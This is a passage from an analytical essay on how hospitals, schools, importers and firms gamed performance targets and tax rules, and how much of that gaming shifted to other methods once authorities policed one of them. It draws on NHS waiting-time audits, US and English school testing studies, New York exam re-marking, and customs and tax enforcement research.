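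In 2004/05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen that quickly. Some of the gap may come from patients misremembering or including time that hospitals didn't count.

Changes over time are more informative than the gap between survey and official figures in a single year, as long as patients' errors in reporting their waits stayed about the same. The share of surveyed patients who reported being seen within four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, up 8 points. The official share rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004/05, up 19 points. The periods don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that A&E waits did improve, by perhaps half as much as hospitals reported.

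The official figure alone could not settle this, because it fits any of four situations that Bevan and Hood distinguish:

- The department sees patients promptly, and no other care suffers.
- It sees them promptly by neglecting work that nobody measures.
- It meets the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, such as leaving patients in ambulances.
- It misses the target and conceals this by manipulating the data.

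Auditing only the records might push a department from falsifying times to neglecting other patients, without changing the reported 96%. The government did not regularly audit even the records. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that ministers preferred not to check because gaming improved the results.

Bristol Eye Hospital is the best-known example of a hospital meeting a target while neglecting other patients. The target covered new patients' first appointments, so managers cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments for existing patients. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (Public Finance, 2003) says these patients went blind or lost some of their sight. The committee's chairman, Tony Wright, later told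 Parliament that the evidence had come from one eye surgeon and that newspapers had inflated the number to hundreds and then thousands (Hansard, 2004). Even the original number is serious, and nobody could have detected the harm from the hospital's waiting times.

### What the waiting-list audits policed

Auditors policed some misreporting on the waiting lists for planned (elective) treatment. A hospital could suspend patients who were medically unfit or couldn't attend, and remove patients who no longer needed treatment. Neither group counted towards the target while off the active list, so a hospital about to miss its target could suspend or remove patients who were ready and waiting.

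In December 2001 the National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* described improper changes at nine trusts. According to Bevan and Hood, the changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records and ranged from junior staff following a mistaken procedure to apparently deliberate manipulation. In five of the nine cases, they were discovered only because outsiders applied pressure. Some had gone on for years, including those at Salford Royal, which lasted from September 1998 to July 2001 according to a table in Hansard (2002).

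To find more cases, the National Audit Office also asked the health department to investigate any trust that had suspended more than 10% of its patients and still had more than 2% waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both conditions. One, in Bath, was already under investigation, and the department's regional offices reviewed the other 12. Hansard (2002) records that the offices found no evidence of improper changes. They may have been right, but they belonged to the same department that wanted the waits to fall. In July 2002 the department reminded chief executives of their duty of "honesty to the public" and promised clearer rules on recording waits (Hansard, 2002).

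In the next, broader audit, the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Most errors were probably not gaming, since Digital Health's *Poor IT Systems Contributing to NHS Waiting List Errors* (2003) reports that computer problems contributed at more than half of the sites. The deliberate methods included offering patients unsuitable appointments and moving them to the bottom of the list when they couldn't attend, according to BBC News' *Hospitals 'fiddled' waiting list figures* (2003).

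At South Manchester, one of the three trusts, managers failed to declare 261 patients who waited longer than 18 months. Laurance (2003) reports in *Waiting list figures fixed in bid to hit NHS targets* that the concealment began in 1996 and lasted five years. If the trust had declared these patients, the health service would have offered them earlier treatment elsewhere. The former chief executive resigned from her new post, and her former deputy was suspended from his. According to Hansard (2003), the department told Parliament that all three trusts had faced outside reviews and disciplinary action.

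It isn't known whether this policing changed how hospitals gamed the lists. The South Manchester case began well before the 2001 audit, so it can't have been a response to the audit. After 2001, suspending more than 10% of patients was a warning sign, so a cautious manager had good reason to avoid it. Removing patients from the lists would have been the obvious replacement, because the 10% test did not count removals.

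Researchers could still check this, because the department collected quarterly figures on suspensions and removals from each hospital. They could compare the 13 trusts that the test identified with similar trusts that had suspended slightly less than 10% of their patients. If suspensions fell faster and improper removals rose faster at the 13 trusts after December 2001, they could calculate a displacement ratio. Separating improper removals from proper ones would be difficult, since both appear in the same count.

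### England and Scotland

The economist Carol Propper led the most thorough search for harm from the waiting-list targets. The British government set health policy for both England and Scotland until 1999, when Scotland got its own administration, which kept a looser waiting-time guarantee without the threat of dismissal. The researchers subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove trends that affected both countries.

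The first study, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), covered 1997/98 to 2003/04. They found that the regime cut the proportion of listed patients waiting over six months by about 20%, and the proportion waiting 12 months or more by about 60%. Published and unpublished data both showed reductions, but of different sizes. The researchers noted that these data could not show unintended consequences.

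A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for such consequences in hospital admission records. It found that the average wait of treated patients in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and waits at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. The shortest waits lengthened by about a day. English hospitals admitted 11% more elective patients than the Scottish trend would predict, without sending patients home sooner or admitting fewer emergencies.

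In England, the share of all admitted patients who died within 30 days fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7%. For emergency heart-attack patients, it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8%. But England and Scotland differed in other ways after 1999, so the targets may not have caused these falls. When Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with each other, those under more pressure from the targets had neither more nor fewer deaths. This is good evidence that the targets did not increase deaths, but it is not good evidence that they reduced them.

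Propper and colleagues did find signs of gaming in the same comparison between hospitals. They measured pressure by the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless it treated them. For each additional percentage point of pressure, hospitals admitted nearly 1% more patients, suspended about 2% more from the waiting list and removed nearly 3% more from it. They estimate that a hospital near the top of the range of pressure would admit about 400 more patients a quarter than one near the bottom, suspend 70 more and remove 180 more. Suspensions and removals rose together, which suggests a general rise in pressure rather than displacement.

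Propper and colleagues think the extra removals were probably either better management of the lists or too few to matter. Long lists contain people who have died, moved away or had their operation elsewhere. But the researchers' measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and they acknowledge that some of those removed may never have received hospital treatment. Their main measure of harm was death, so it does not capture an extra year of pain while waiting for a new hip, or loss of sight after a cancelled follow-up.

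A third way to keep patients out of the target was to class their treatment as planned, a category meant for cases such as a second hip replacement that has to follow the first. The share of patients in this category rose by about 9 percentage points in England relative to Scotland. Propper and colleagues doubt that the targets caused this, because the rise began before the regime and was no greater in hospitals under more pressure. The second reason is fairly weak, because hospitals class patients as planned when they first join the list. This relieves future pressure, but the researchers measured only current pressure.

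Money may be one reason hospitals met the targets with so little visible harm. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* associates the shorter waits of the 2000s partly with a greater supply of care, and Propper and colleagues suggest that extra resources made it easier to reorganise services. Here, gaming shifts less when hospitals have the resources to make real improvements. English hospitals could hire staff and open clinics, while American veterans' clinics faced a 14-day target without enough staff to meet it. The same sanctions might do more damage when budgets are tight.

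### Emergency waits and deaths

Two studies of the four-hour target also found large benefits. In one of them, *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman checked whether English hospitals with A&E departments had met the target by neglecting other work or making waits appear shorter. They found very large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of either problem. But the study was poorly suited to detecting patients held in ambulances, because a department's records don't include waits that end before the hospital's clock starts.

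In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used individual patients' records and the cluster of departures just before four hours to estimate the target's effects. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target, using patients whose waits it was unlikely to affect, and compared this with the actual distribution. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also gave these patients more tests and treatment and admitted more of them to hospital, which cost money and may sometimes have been done only to meet the target. Even so, deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%.

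The fall in deaths suggests that the cluster of waits just inside the limit was not simply a result of cheating, though such clusters are often taken as a sign of it, as with the ambulance times. Some of the recorded times may have been false, but false records would not have prevented deaths, so many patients must have received faster or better care. Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions. Their method compares what happened to patients whose waits were near the limit with what would have happened to them without the target. It would miss harm to people elsewhere, such as a patient whose operation the hospital cancelled to free a bed.

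These studies are compatible with Bevan and Hood's examples. Hospitals could shorten most waits honestly while some held patients in ambulances or improperly removed them from waiting lists. Statistical studies show the average effect better than inspections do, but are worse at finding harm to small groups. None of the three research teams tested what happened after auditors stopped a particular form of gaming, so their reassuring results are evidence more about the effects of targets than about the effects of policing gaming.

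Bevan later concluded that sanctions can work when targets accurately measure important aspects of performance and are hard to manipulate. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* lists ambulance response times among the suitable measures, which is surprising given the Wiltshire case. According to the same summary, Scotland later matched England's performance by holding its hospitals more firmly to their targets.

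### From 18 weeks to league tables

The limit on elective waits kept falling after the star ratings ended and reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation. The 18 weeks ran from the family doctor's referral to the start of treatment. Earlier targets had timed the wait for a first appointment and the wait for admission separately, so a delay between those two waits could go uncounted.

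Recording problems continued under the new standard. In 2014 the National Audit Office found errors in recorded waits and inconsistencies in how trusts measured them. North West London Hospitals had not properly recorded waits for 2,700 elective inpatients, 60% of the total, according to the trade journal HSJ. Barnet and Chase Farm had not monitored more than 2,000 patients on its list. These may have been honest mistakes, but police were investigating allegations that staff at Colchester had falsified waits for cancer treatment.

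Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that by 2024 the English health service was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time standards in its constitution. They include treating 92% of elective patients within 18 weeks and dealing with 95% of A&E patients within four hours. In autumn 2025 the official figures were about 62% and 75%. Hospitals this far from a target have little reason to game it, just as a manager gives up on a target when meeting it would be worse for them than the penalty for missing it.

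Lower interim targets restore that reason because more hospitals can reach them. NHS England, which runs the service, has asked for 70% within 18 weeks and 82% within four hours by March 2027. The government has promised to restore the full 18-week standard by 2029. Sanctions have also returned. In September 2025 the health service began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts. The best trusts get more freedom, and senior managers at the worst may have their pay cut. The commentary site Health Policy Insight has predicted a return of "targets and terror".

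In waiting-list validation, hospitals contact the people on their lists and remove those who no longer need treatment, which makes the lists more accurate if they do it carefully. In 2025 NHS England paid trusts for extra removals. A patient who loses a place after missing a text message looks the same in the figures as one who has recovered. Independent researchers could tell the two apart by following up a random sample of removed patients, which would also fill the gap that Propper and colleagues acknowledged in their study.

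Corridor care, in which hospitals treat patients in hallways because wards are full, raises a problem similar to hospitals' earlier relabelling of trolleys as beds. If hospitals decide for themselves when a space counts as a corridor, a stricter count could lead them to rename spaces instead of finding beds, so a sudden fall in the count would not prove that care had improved. A high count is not evidence of gaming either, because overcrowding alone can fill corridors.

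The 18-week standard still does not cover follow-up appointments, because the clock stops when treatment starts. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *College comment on the Public Accounts Committee enquiry on NHS waiting times* says that eye care has more follow-up waits than any other specialty, and calls for hospitals to give these appointments higher priority. An understaffed eye clinic can improve its official figure by seeing new patients first, as managers did in Bristol.

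## School test accountability in pupil records

Schools can move pupils in and out of their figures much as hospitals can with patients on a waiting list, but this is easier to trace in schools because education authorities test the same children year after year. Researchers can see who sat a test, who missed it, and whether a sudden gain lasted. Several American studies have used such records to show that schools gamed their results, but far fewer followed what schools did after an authority blocked one way of doing so. The best example is New York, where inflated exam marks all but vanished between 2010 and 2013, and the main response researchers could measure was an increase in pupils retaking the exam.

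### How test scores decide a school's rating

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required American states to test pupils and to judge each school by the share reaching a "proficient" standard. Each school had to make enough progress every year, both overall and within groups such as pupils with disabilities. If a school kept failing, its pupils could gain the right to transfer, and the state could restructure it. Some cities had similar systems earlier. From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could remove the whole staff if the school didn't improve.

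England has published results for each secondary school since 1992, and newspapers rank the schools in league tables. For many years the main figure was the share of pupils who got a C or better in at least five GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16.

Apart from teaching better, a school has four main ways to raise such figures:

- teaching to the test, by drilling the topics and question types that the test uses;
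- choosing who is tested, by exempting weak pupils or getting them to leave;
- concentrating on pupils near the pass mark, since only they are likely to change the pass rate;
- altering answers or marks.

Altering answers is misreporting, while teaching to the test and concentrating on borderline pupils are output distortion. Choosing who is tested is misreporting if a school labels a pupil disabled but teaches the pupil exactly as before, because only the record changes. It is output distortion if the pupil leaves and misses out on schooling.

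### Gains that disappear on another test

A test covers a small part of a subject, and teachers learn which part. Scores can then rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, which researchers call score inflation. Daniel Koretz and colleagues demonstrated it in 1991 in a large American school district that had replaced its standardised test with a competitor's. The average third-grade mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, then returned to its old level within four years. When Koretz and colleagues gave the old test to some of the later classes, those pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district still used it.

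The teachers had apparently moved their preparation from the old test to the new one. The gain on the new test roughly equalled the loss on the old one, which would be a displacement ratio of about one. This figure is rough because the study had no comparison district that kept its old test, and some of the change may be ordinary familiarity with a format. But replacing a test acts like policing because it makes preparation for the old test useless. The result resembles Courty and Marschke's account of managers who study each new measure in turn.

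In a 2005 study, Brian Jacob found a similar gap between tests in Chicago. After the 1996 reform, scores rose steeply on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which determined probation, but pupils made no comparable gain on a state test with lower stakes. Teachers also gave less attention to science and social studies, as the multitask model predicts, and schools put more weak pupils into special education or made them repeat a year. These changes came after the reward was introduced, but nobody had blocked any of these methods beforehand, so their growth is evidence of gaming but not of displacement.

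Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) studied which Chicago pupils gained from high-stakes testing by comparing pupils who took a test after it began to count with earlier pupils who had similar past scores. Those in the middle of the range improved, while roughly the bottom fifth did not. Teachers may have neglected the weakest pupils because they seemed certain to fail, or the new lessons may have suited the middle best. Kettl and Han (2018) point out in *Cat and Mouse* that No Child Left Behind required separate results for each group of pupils partly to discourage schools from neglecting the weakest. Because that rule protects groups rather than individual pupils, a school could still concentrate on the borderline pupils within every group.

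### Altered answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched for teachers who changed their pupils' answer sheets, using the answers that every Chicago pupil in grades three to eight gave to each question between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs. One was a large gain in a class's scores that disappeared the following year, because altered answers teach pupils nothing. They ranked each class from 0 to 1 on its average gain this year and on the same pupils' gain the next year, and calculated

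$$(\text{this year's rank})^2 + (1 - \text{next year's rank})^2.$$

A class ranked 0.5 in both years scores 0.5. A class ranked 0.95 and then 0.10 scores about 1.7.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as a run of identical answers across many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. In most of the data, these patterns had almost no relationship with large swings in scores, but among the classes with the strangest answers, large swings were much more common. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 4 to 5% of classes a year.

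After 1996, two new policies each increased the rate of cheating in low-scoring classes by roughly half a percentage point. One put schools on probation, and the other made pupils who failed repeat a year. These increases are large, since the average rate on any one test was 1.1%. There was no such rise in classes with average or high scores.

Jacob and Levitt's method catches mainly crude cheating. When they simulated a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, it detected the cheating 4% of the time. They also left out a common practice in which almost every pupil's paper ended with a string of the same letter, presumably because someone had filled in the blanks. If Chicago had begun to punish teachers on this evidence, a careful cheat could have avoided detection by changing fewer answers.

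In spring 2002 the city began to act on suspected cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe how they helped officials choose 117 classes to retest under close supervision a few weeks after the official test. They suspected cheating in 76 of the classes and included the other 41 for comparison. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The most suspicious classes had gained 28.8 points in reading and lost 16.2 on the retest. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points and kept all of them, while randomly chosen classes lost 2.3.

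The city investigated 29 classrooms. Until then, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one occasion in the previous decade when it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test. The city had the resources to retest only about 120 classes, so it did not retest many others that looked just as suspicious. Those classes would have made a reasonable comparison group for checking whether the retested teachers stopped altering answers the next year, and whether they then drilled more or sent more pupils to special education than the teachers who were not retested. Jacob and Levitt left the deterrent effect for later work. They predicted that if cheating of this kind ended, schools would still have a "virtually infinite number of dimensions" along which to game the system, but they did not test this.

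### Pupils whose scores don't count

Florida began testing pupils to evaluate schools in 1996–97. The state left out the scores of pupils in most disability categories, including learning disabilities, a category that leaves room for judgement. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, using more than four million yearly records. The share of pupils in excluded categories rose from 7.3% to 10.8%.

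Part of that rise came before the test, so Figlio and Getzler compared each pupil's classification across years and allowed for existing trends. They estimate that testing raised the chance of an excluded classification by about 1 percentage point for better-off pupils and 5 points for those who qualified for free school lunches, a sign of low family income. The 5-point estimate looks high, since the raw rate for the poorer group rose by only 2.6 points after testing began. In the two counties that also had earlier test scores, the estimates are 1.2 points for better-off pupils and 2.8 points for poorer pupils when each group has its own trend.

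The grade at which pupils were reclassified is more convincing evidence of gaming than the size of the increase. Fourth grade was the first in which scores counted. Between third and fourth grade, the share of poorer, previously unclassified pupils whom schools moved into an excluded category rose from 3.3% to 3.8%, and no other elementary transition changed noticeably. Schools with many poor pupils, which were most threatened by the ratings, reclassified more.

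From 1999, a later Florida scheme let pupils at repeatedly failing schools take a voucher to a private school. Chakrabarti and Schwartz found that failing schools then classified more pupils into excluded categories. Rajashri Chakrabarti's own study of the scheme found the increase among pupils with limited English but none in special education. She attributed the difference to another voucher, which let disabled pupils leave and take their funding with them. Schools therefore risked losing money if they labelled a pupil disabled, but not if they used the language label. This fits the theory that effort goes to the cheaper route. It doesn't show that schools switched from one label to the other, because both were available, with the same difference in financial risk, from nearly the start.

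In the 1990s Texas rated schools on pass rates that left out special-education pupils, even those who took the test. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback compared schools where a few more exemptions would have raised the rating with schools where they would have made no difference, and found moderate strategic exemption. In 1999 the state closed this loophole by counting the scores of special-education pupils who took the test. Schools could still keep a pupil's score out by exempting the pupil from the test altogether, and Education Week (2000) reported that exemptions rose statewide that year.

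Figures from the Texas Education Agency (1999) allow a rough displacement ratio:

| Share of eligible pupils | 1998 | 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and counted | 76.0% | 84.2% | +8.2 |
| Tested but not counted | 15.1% | 5.1% | −10.0 |
| Not tested | 8.9% | 10.7% | +1.8 |

The share of pupils who went untested rose 1.8 points while the uncounted share fell 10.0 points, a ratio of 0.18, or about 18 more untested pupils for every 100 who left the uncounted group. But much of the 10-point fall wasn't gaming, because most pupils in special education really had disabilities and the state also began to count some tests in Spanish that year. If only half of the fall was gaming, and all of the rise in untested pupils was, the ratio would be 0.36. These figures have no comparison state, but pupil-level comparisons within Texas also indicate that the new rule raised exemptions,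 mostly for pupils with low past scores.

The shift seems to have been partly temporary. The Texas Education Agency's *2000 Comprehensive Biennial Report on Texas Public Schools* (2000) reports that over 90% of pupils were tested the next year, with fewer exemptions. But the pupils whom schools exempted in response to the new rule became less likely to finish high school and to have a job as adults. Pupils whose scores didn't count in 1998 still took the test, so teachers had some reason to prepare them for it.

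The Texas Observer (2002) wrote of the state education agency, "As the TEA cracks down on one scheme, another surfaces." The Texas record supports one such shift, from uncounted scores to exemptions. Pushing pupils out of school is much harder to place in this sequence. Texas schools could also raise their scores by encouraging weak pupils to drop out, as Deming (2016) explains, but the share of Black and Hispanic pupils repeating ninth grade had been climbing since about 1982, long before the 1999 rule. Researchers also disagreed about the extent of the gaming. The education researcher Walter Haney argued that exemptions and dropouts explained why the tenth-grade pass rate rose from 52% to 72% between 1994 and 1998. The Fordham Institute's *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth* (2002) summarises a reply by Toenjes and Dworkin, who rejected that explanation.

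No Child Left Behind required all states to count pupils with disabilities. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then find new reasons to classify pupils as disabled. A weak pupil classified this way might get extra time in the test, which can help anyone. A fairly able pupil with mild dyslexia could raise the disabled group's pass rate. Both would be displacement, but Figlio and Getzler wrote in 2002, before schools had time to try either.

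### New York stops schools re-marking their own papers

Pupils in New York State had to pass five Regents exams to graduate from high school. The usual pass mark was 65 out of 100, but 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, and they had to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

The results bunched just above the pass mark, in an extreme threshold effect. Pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, according to Andrews (2016). Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated how many scores teachers had raised, using 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores outside the suspicious range and used it to predict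 the number at each score inside it. Too few papers just below the pass mark, and too many at or just above it, indicated inflation:

$$\text{inflated share} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share missing below} + \text{excess share at or just above}).$$

The number of scores missing just below the pass mark usually about equalled the number of extra scores just above it, as it should if teachers raised failing papers to a pass. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated about 6% of all papers, and 44% of those near enough to the pass mark to be worth inflating. Second marking alone can't explain this, because honest corrections would have lowered some scores as well as raising others.

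The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice in February 2011. In May the state banned schools from marking any answer a second time. The city then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools grade the papers. It started with about half its high schools in June 2012 and included all of them by June 2013. The table shows the share of papers near the 65 mark whose scores teachers inflated.

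| June exams | Who marked | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with second marking | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, once only | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Trial schools centrally, others as in 2011 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | All centrally | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 row is unusually good evidence that central marking worked, because the other schools provide a comparison group. Officials did not choose the trial schools at random, but the two groups had similar past results.

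The 2011 row may include a little displacement. Some of the remaining 13 to 17% may have come from teachers who marked generously the first time because they could no longer revisit a failing paper. Other teachers may have ignored the ban, or always marked generously. The records contain only final scores, which aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Total inflation still fell by about four fifths, and central marking removed the rest.

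The main visible response was honest work. Among pupils who scored near the pass mark, the share who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, but the share who had passed within two years fell by only 11 points because many more retook the exam. Some did much better the second time, and the share scoring 75 or more within two years rose by about 4 points. This response corresponds to the extra clinics in the hospital example.

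Dee and colleagues also provide some evidence that schools that could no longer inflate marks did not instead keep weak pupils from sitting the exam. The mix of pupils taking the early exams in science, mathematics and world history did not change systematically after the reforms. The study leaves out special-education pupils, so a sudden rise in reclassifying pupils as special-education could have gone undetected, though it would probably have changed the mix among those who remained.

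Teachers still set the marks for coursework, and Dee and colleagues think it likely that they inflate those too. If teachers inflated coursework marks more after 2011, to help pupils who had failed the exam, the study would not have detected it. Comparing 2012 coursework marks at the trial schools with those at other schools could reveal it, because only one group had just lost the power to inflate exam scores.

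New York's teachers may also have had less reason than most to look for a replacement for score inflation. Inflation did not grow as ratings became more important, as it should have if teachers were protecting their school's rating. In 2001 and 2002, before either the federal or the city rating system, teachers inflated 60% of papers near a pass mark, compared with 42% once both systems were running. Schools that had just failed the federal standard inflated no more than schools that had met it (44% in both groups), and in an experiment that paid staff for better results, the schools eligible for the money inflated slightly less. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of a narrow failure. Retakes serve that motive well, but a head teacher afraid of losing a job can't wait two years for a pupil to pass, so the New York result may understate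 displacement where managers are under threat.

When score inflation stopped, some pupils learned more, but others left without a diploma. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because the pupil never went back to learn the basics. Similarly, when Romania put cameras in exam rooms, fraud fell, but poor pupils' access to college also fell.

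From the 2027–28 school year, New York plans to stop requiring pupils to pass Regents exams to graduate. Massachusetts voters abolished their state's test requirement in November 2024. Without such a requirement, teachers have less reason to inflate exam scores, but a diploma depends more on marks awarded by the pupil's own school. Researchers could check whether those marks rise by comparing them with both states' earlier records.

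### From vocational courses to missing pupils in England

The best-known account of gaming that moves from place to place comes from English schools. It has three stages, and the dates support the link between the first and second much better than the link between the second and third.

The gaming began with "equivalents", vocational qualifications that the league tables treated as GCSEs. A single course in computing could count as four. The government reported that entries for equivalents rose from about 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. From 2006 the five good grades in the headline figure had to include English and mathematics, but one vocational course could still fill the other three places. The economist Alison Wolf, who reviewed vocational education for the government in 2011, concluded that the tables encouraged schools to enter pupils for courses that did them little good. In response,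 ministers cut the number of equivalents that counted from more than 3,000 to 125, starting with the 2014 tables, and let each count as only one GCSE.

Schools then turned to the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in basic office software. It counted as one GCSE, and some schools taught it in about three days. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016. The government stopped counting it in the tables from 2018.

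This looks like displacement, because schools moved from easy qualifications that no longer counted to an easy one that still did, for the same reward. But at the same time, in 2016, the government replaced the five-grade figure with Progress 8, which compares each pupil's results in eight subjects with those of pupils who had similar scores at age 11. Three of the eight places were open to almost any approved qualification, and an empty place scored zero, so a school would have wanted a quick eighth subject for a pupil with only seven even if equivalents had never existed. Pupil records could help separate the two causes. If the 2014 cut drove the switch, then among schools with the same number of empty places to fill, those that had relied most on equivalents should have taken up the computer licence most.

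The third stage is "off-rolling", in which a school gets a pupil to leave for the school's own benefit without a formal exclusion. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, found that about 19,000 pupils left their school between January 2016 and January 2017, in the run-up to their final exam year or early in it. About half did not move to another state-funded school. Some had moved abroad, gone to a private school or chosen home education, so the figure is an upper limit on off-rolling in that group.

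The end of the computer licence can't have caused those departures, because the licence still counted in summer 2017. The Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, also found tens of thousands of unexplained exits among pupils who finished school in 2011, before the government cut the equivalents.

Progress 8 is a more likely cause of any increase. Under the old figure, a pupil who failed everything hurt the school no more than one who narrowly missed the fifth good grade, but under Progress 8 the first pupil does much more harm. For example, if a school of 100 pupils would otherwise average zero, and five pupils who should have averaged grade 4 sit no exams, each of them scores −4 and the school's average falls to about −0.2. Schools with an average below −0.5 were classed as failing. If the five pupils leave before the official count in January of their final year, they don't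 affect the average. Because every grade counted under the new measure, schools had less incentive to concentrate on borderline pupils, but keeping the weakest pupils could now lower a school's score by more.

A shift to off-rolling would be a kind of displacement, but caused by a new measure rather than by the ban on a computer certificate. In 2018 the government limited how far one pupil's score could lower a school's average, which reduced the incentive for off-rolling without requiring anyone to detect it. In 2019 Ofsted began looking for off-rolling more systematically in its inspections.

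## Enforcement studies that measured the replacement behaviour

England's education ministry tended to ban a qualification and change the headline measure at about the same time, so it is hard to say which of the two shifted the gaming. A few studies of customs, taxes, clinics, road building and fish markets largely avoid this problem, and they come closer than any other evidence to meeting Guerette's standard. In these studies, enforcement tightened at a known time, usually for only some people, and in three field experiments a lottery decided who faced it. The researchers measured a likely replacement as well as the policed behaviour.

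Most people in these studies were not staff working to a target. An importer who undervalues a shipment wants a low figure, while a hospital manager wants a good one. But in both cases money depends on the reported number, an authority checks one way of changing it, and the financial incentive remains after the check. The comparison is limited because a smuggler keeps the proceeds, while a manager mostly protects a job. The Indian nurses and American executives below are closest to managers under a target because they had a stated standard to meet.

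### Where nearly all of it moved

In 1989 the Philippines required goods from nine Asian countries to pass an inspection before they left port. Private inspectors checked the value and tariff category of each shipment to stop importers from underpaying duty. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or by understating the value of those worth slightly more than $5,000. The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, both times without warning.

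*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from everywhere else, which needed no inspection. At first importers used smaller shipments. After May, the share of goods from the nine countries arriving in shipments of $500 to $2,500 rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when the threshold reached $500. Over the whole reform, the share arriving in shipments of $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to other countries. Almost none of this trade shifted to shipments below $500, but the share going to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers can import materials free of duty and inspection, rose by 2.7 points.

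These figures give a displacement ratio of 1.6. The margin of error is wide enough that the true ratio may be one, meaning total avoidance did not change, or even lower. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer that used to split shipments could move its factory into a zone and owe no duty. But Yang could not observe goods that bypassed customs, so some displacement may be missing from the count.

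The shift to the zones was larger for goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. The tariff should not have mattered if importers wanted only to avoid the delay of an inspection. Yang explains the pattern with a model in which each method of evasion has a fixed cost and a running cost. Splitting shipments costs little to start but is expensive on a large scale. Using a zone requires a front company or a cooperative firm inside it, and after that evasion is cheap.

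This can push the ratio above one. Suppose an importer owes $10,000 in duty, and evading a share $s$ of it by splitting shipments costs $10,000s^2$ dollars. The importer does best by evading half, which saves $5,000 at a cost of $2,500, for a net gain of $2,500. A zone costs $3,000 to set up and $5,000s^2$ dollars to run. With a zone, the importer would evade the full $10,000 but gain only $2,000 after costs, so splitting is better. If the government doubles the cost of splitting, the most the importer can gain from it drops to $1,250, so the importer switches to the zone and evades the full $10,000. Evasion by splitting falls by $5,000 and evasion through the zone rises by $10,000, so the ratio is 2.

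An importer who owes only $5,000 would never recover the cost of setting up in a zone, and simply evades less. In general, if $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the running-cost factors of the policed method and the replacement, and $F$ is the extra fixed cost of the replacement, switching pays when the duty owed exceeds

$$2\sqrt{\frac{k_1k_2F}{k_1-k_2}}.$$

In the example, doubling $k_1$ lowers this threshold from about $11,000 to about $8,900, and the importers who switch are those who owe between these two amounts.

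Yang estimates that the reform left the government about $37 million worse off in the 15 months after November 1990. The government collected $21.9 million more in duty on small shipments but lost $33.3 million on goods that went through the zones. Inspecting the small shipments cost another $28 million, because inspectors charged at least $225 each time, even for a consignment worth $500. Some savings on fees offset part of the loss.

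Ecuador's tax authority had outside information about firms' sales, and it notified firms whose reported revenue looked too low. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that most of these firms did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and they matched the authority's estimate if the notice included it. But they also raised their reported costs on the same tax return by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. A firm that reported $100,000 in previously hidden sales therefore added only about $4,000 to its taxable profit.

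The displacement ratio is 0.96 if all the added costs were false. Some were probably real, since a firm that hides sales has reason to hide the related purchases too. If half were real, the ratio would be 0.48. The ratio leaves out firms that ignored the notice, which changed neither their reported sales nor their reported costs.

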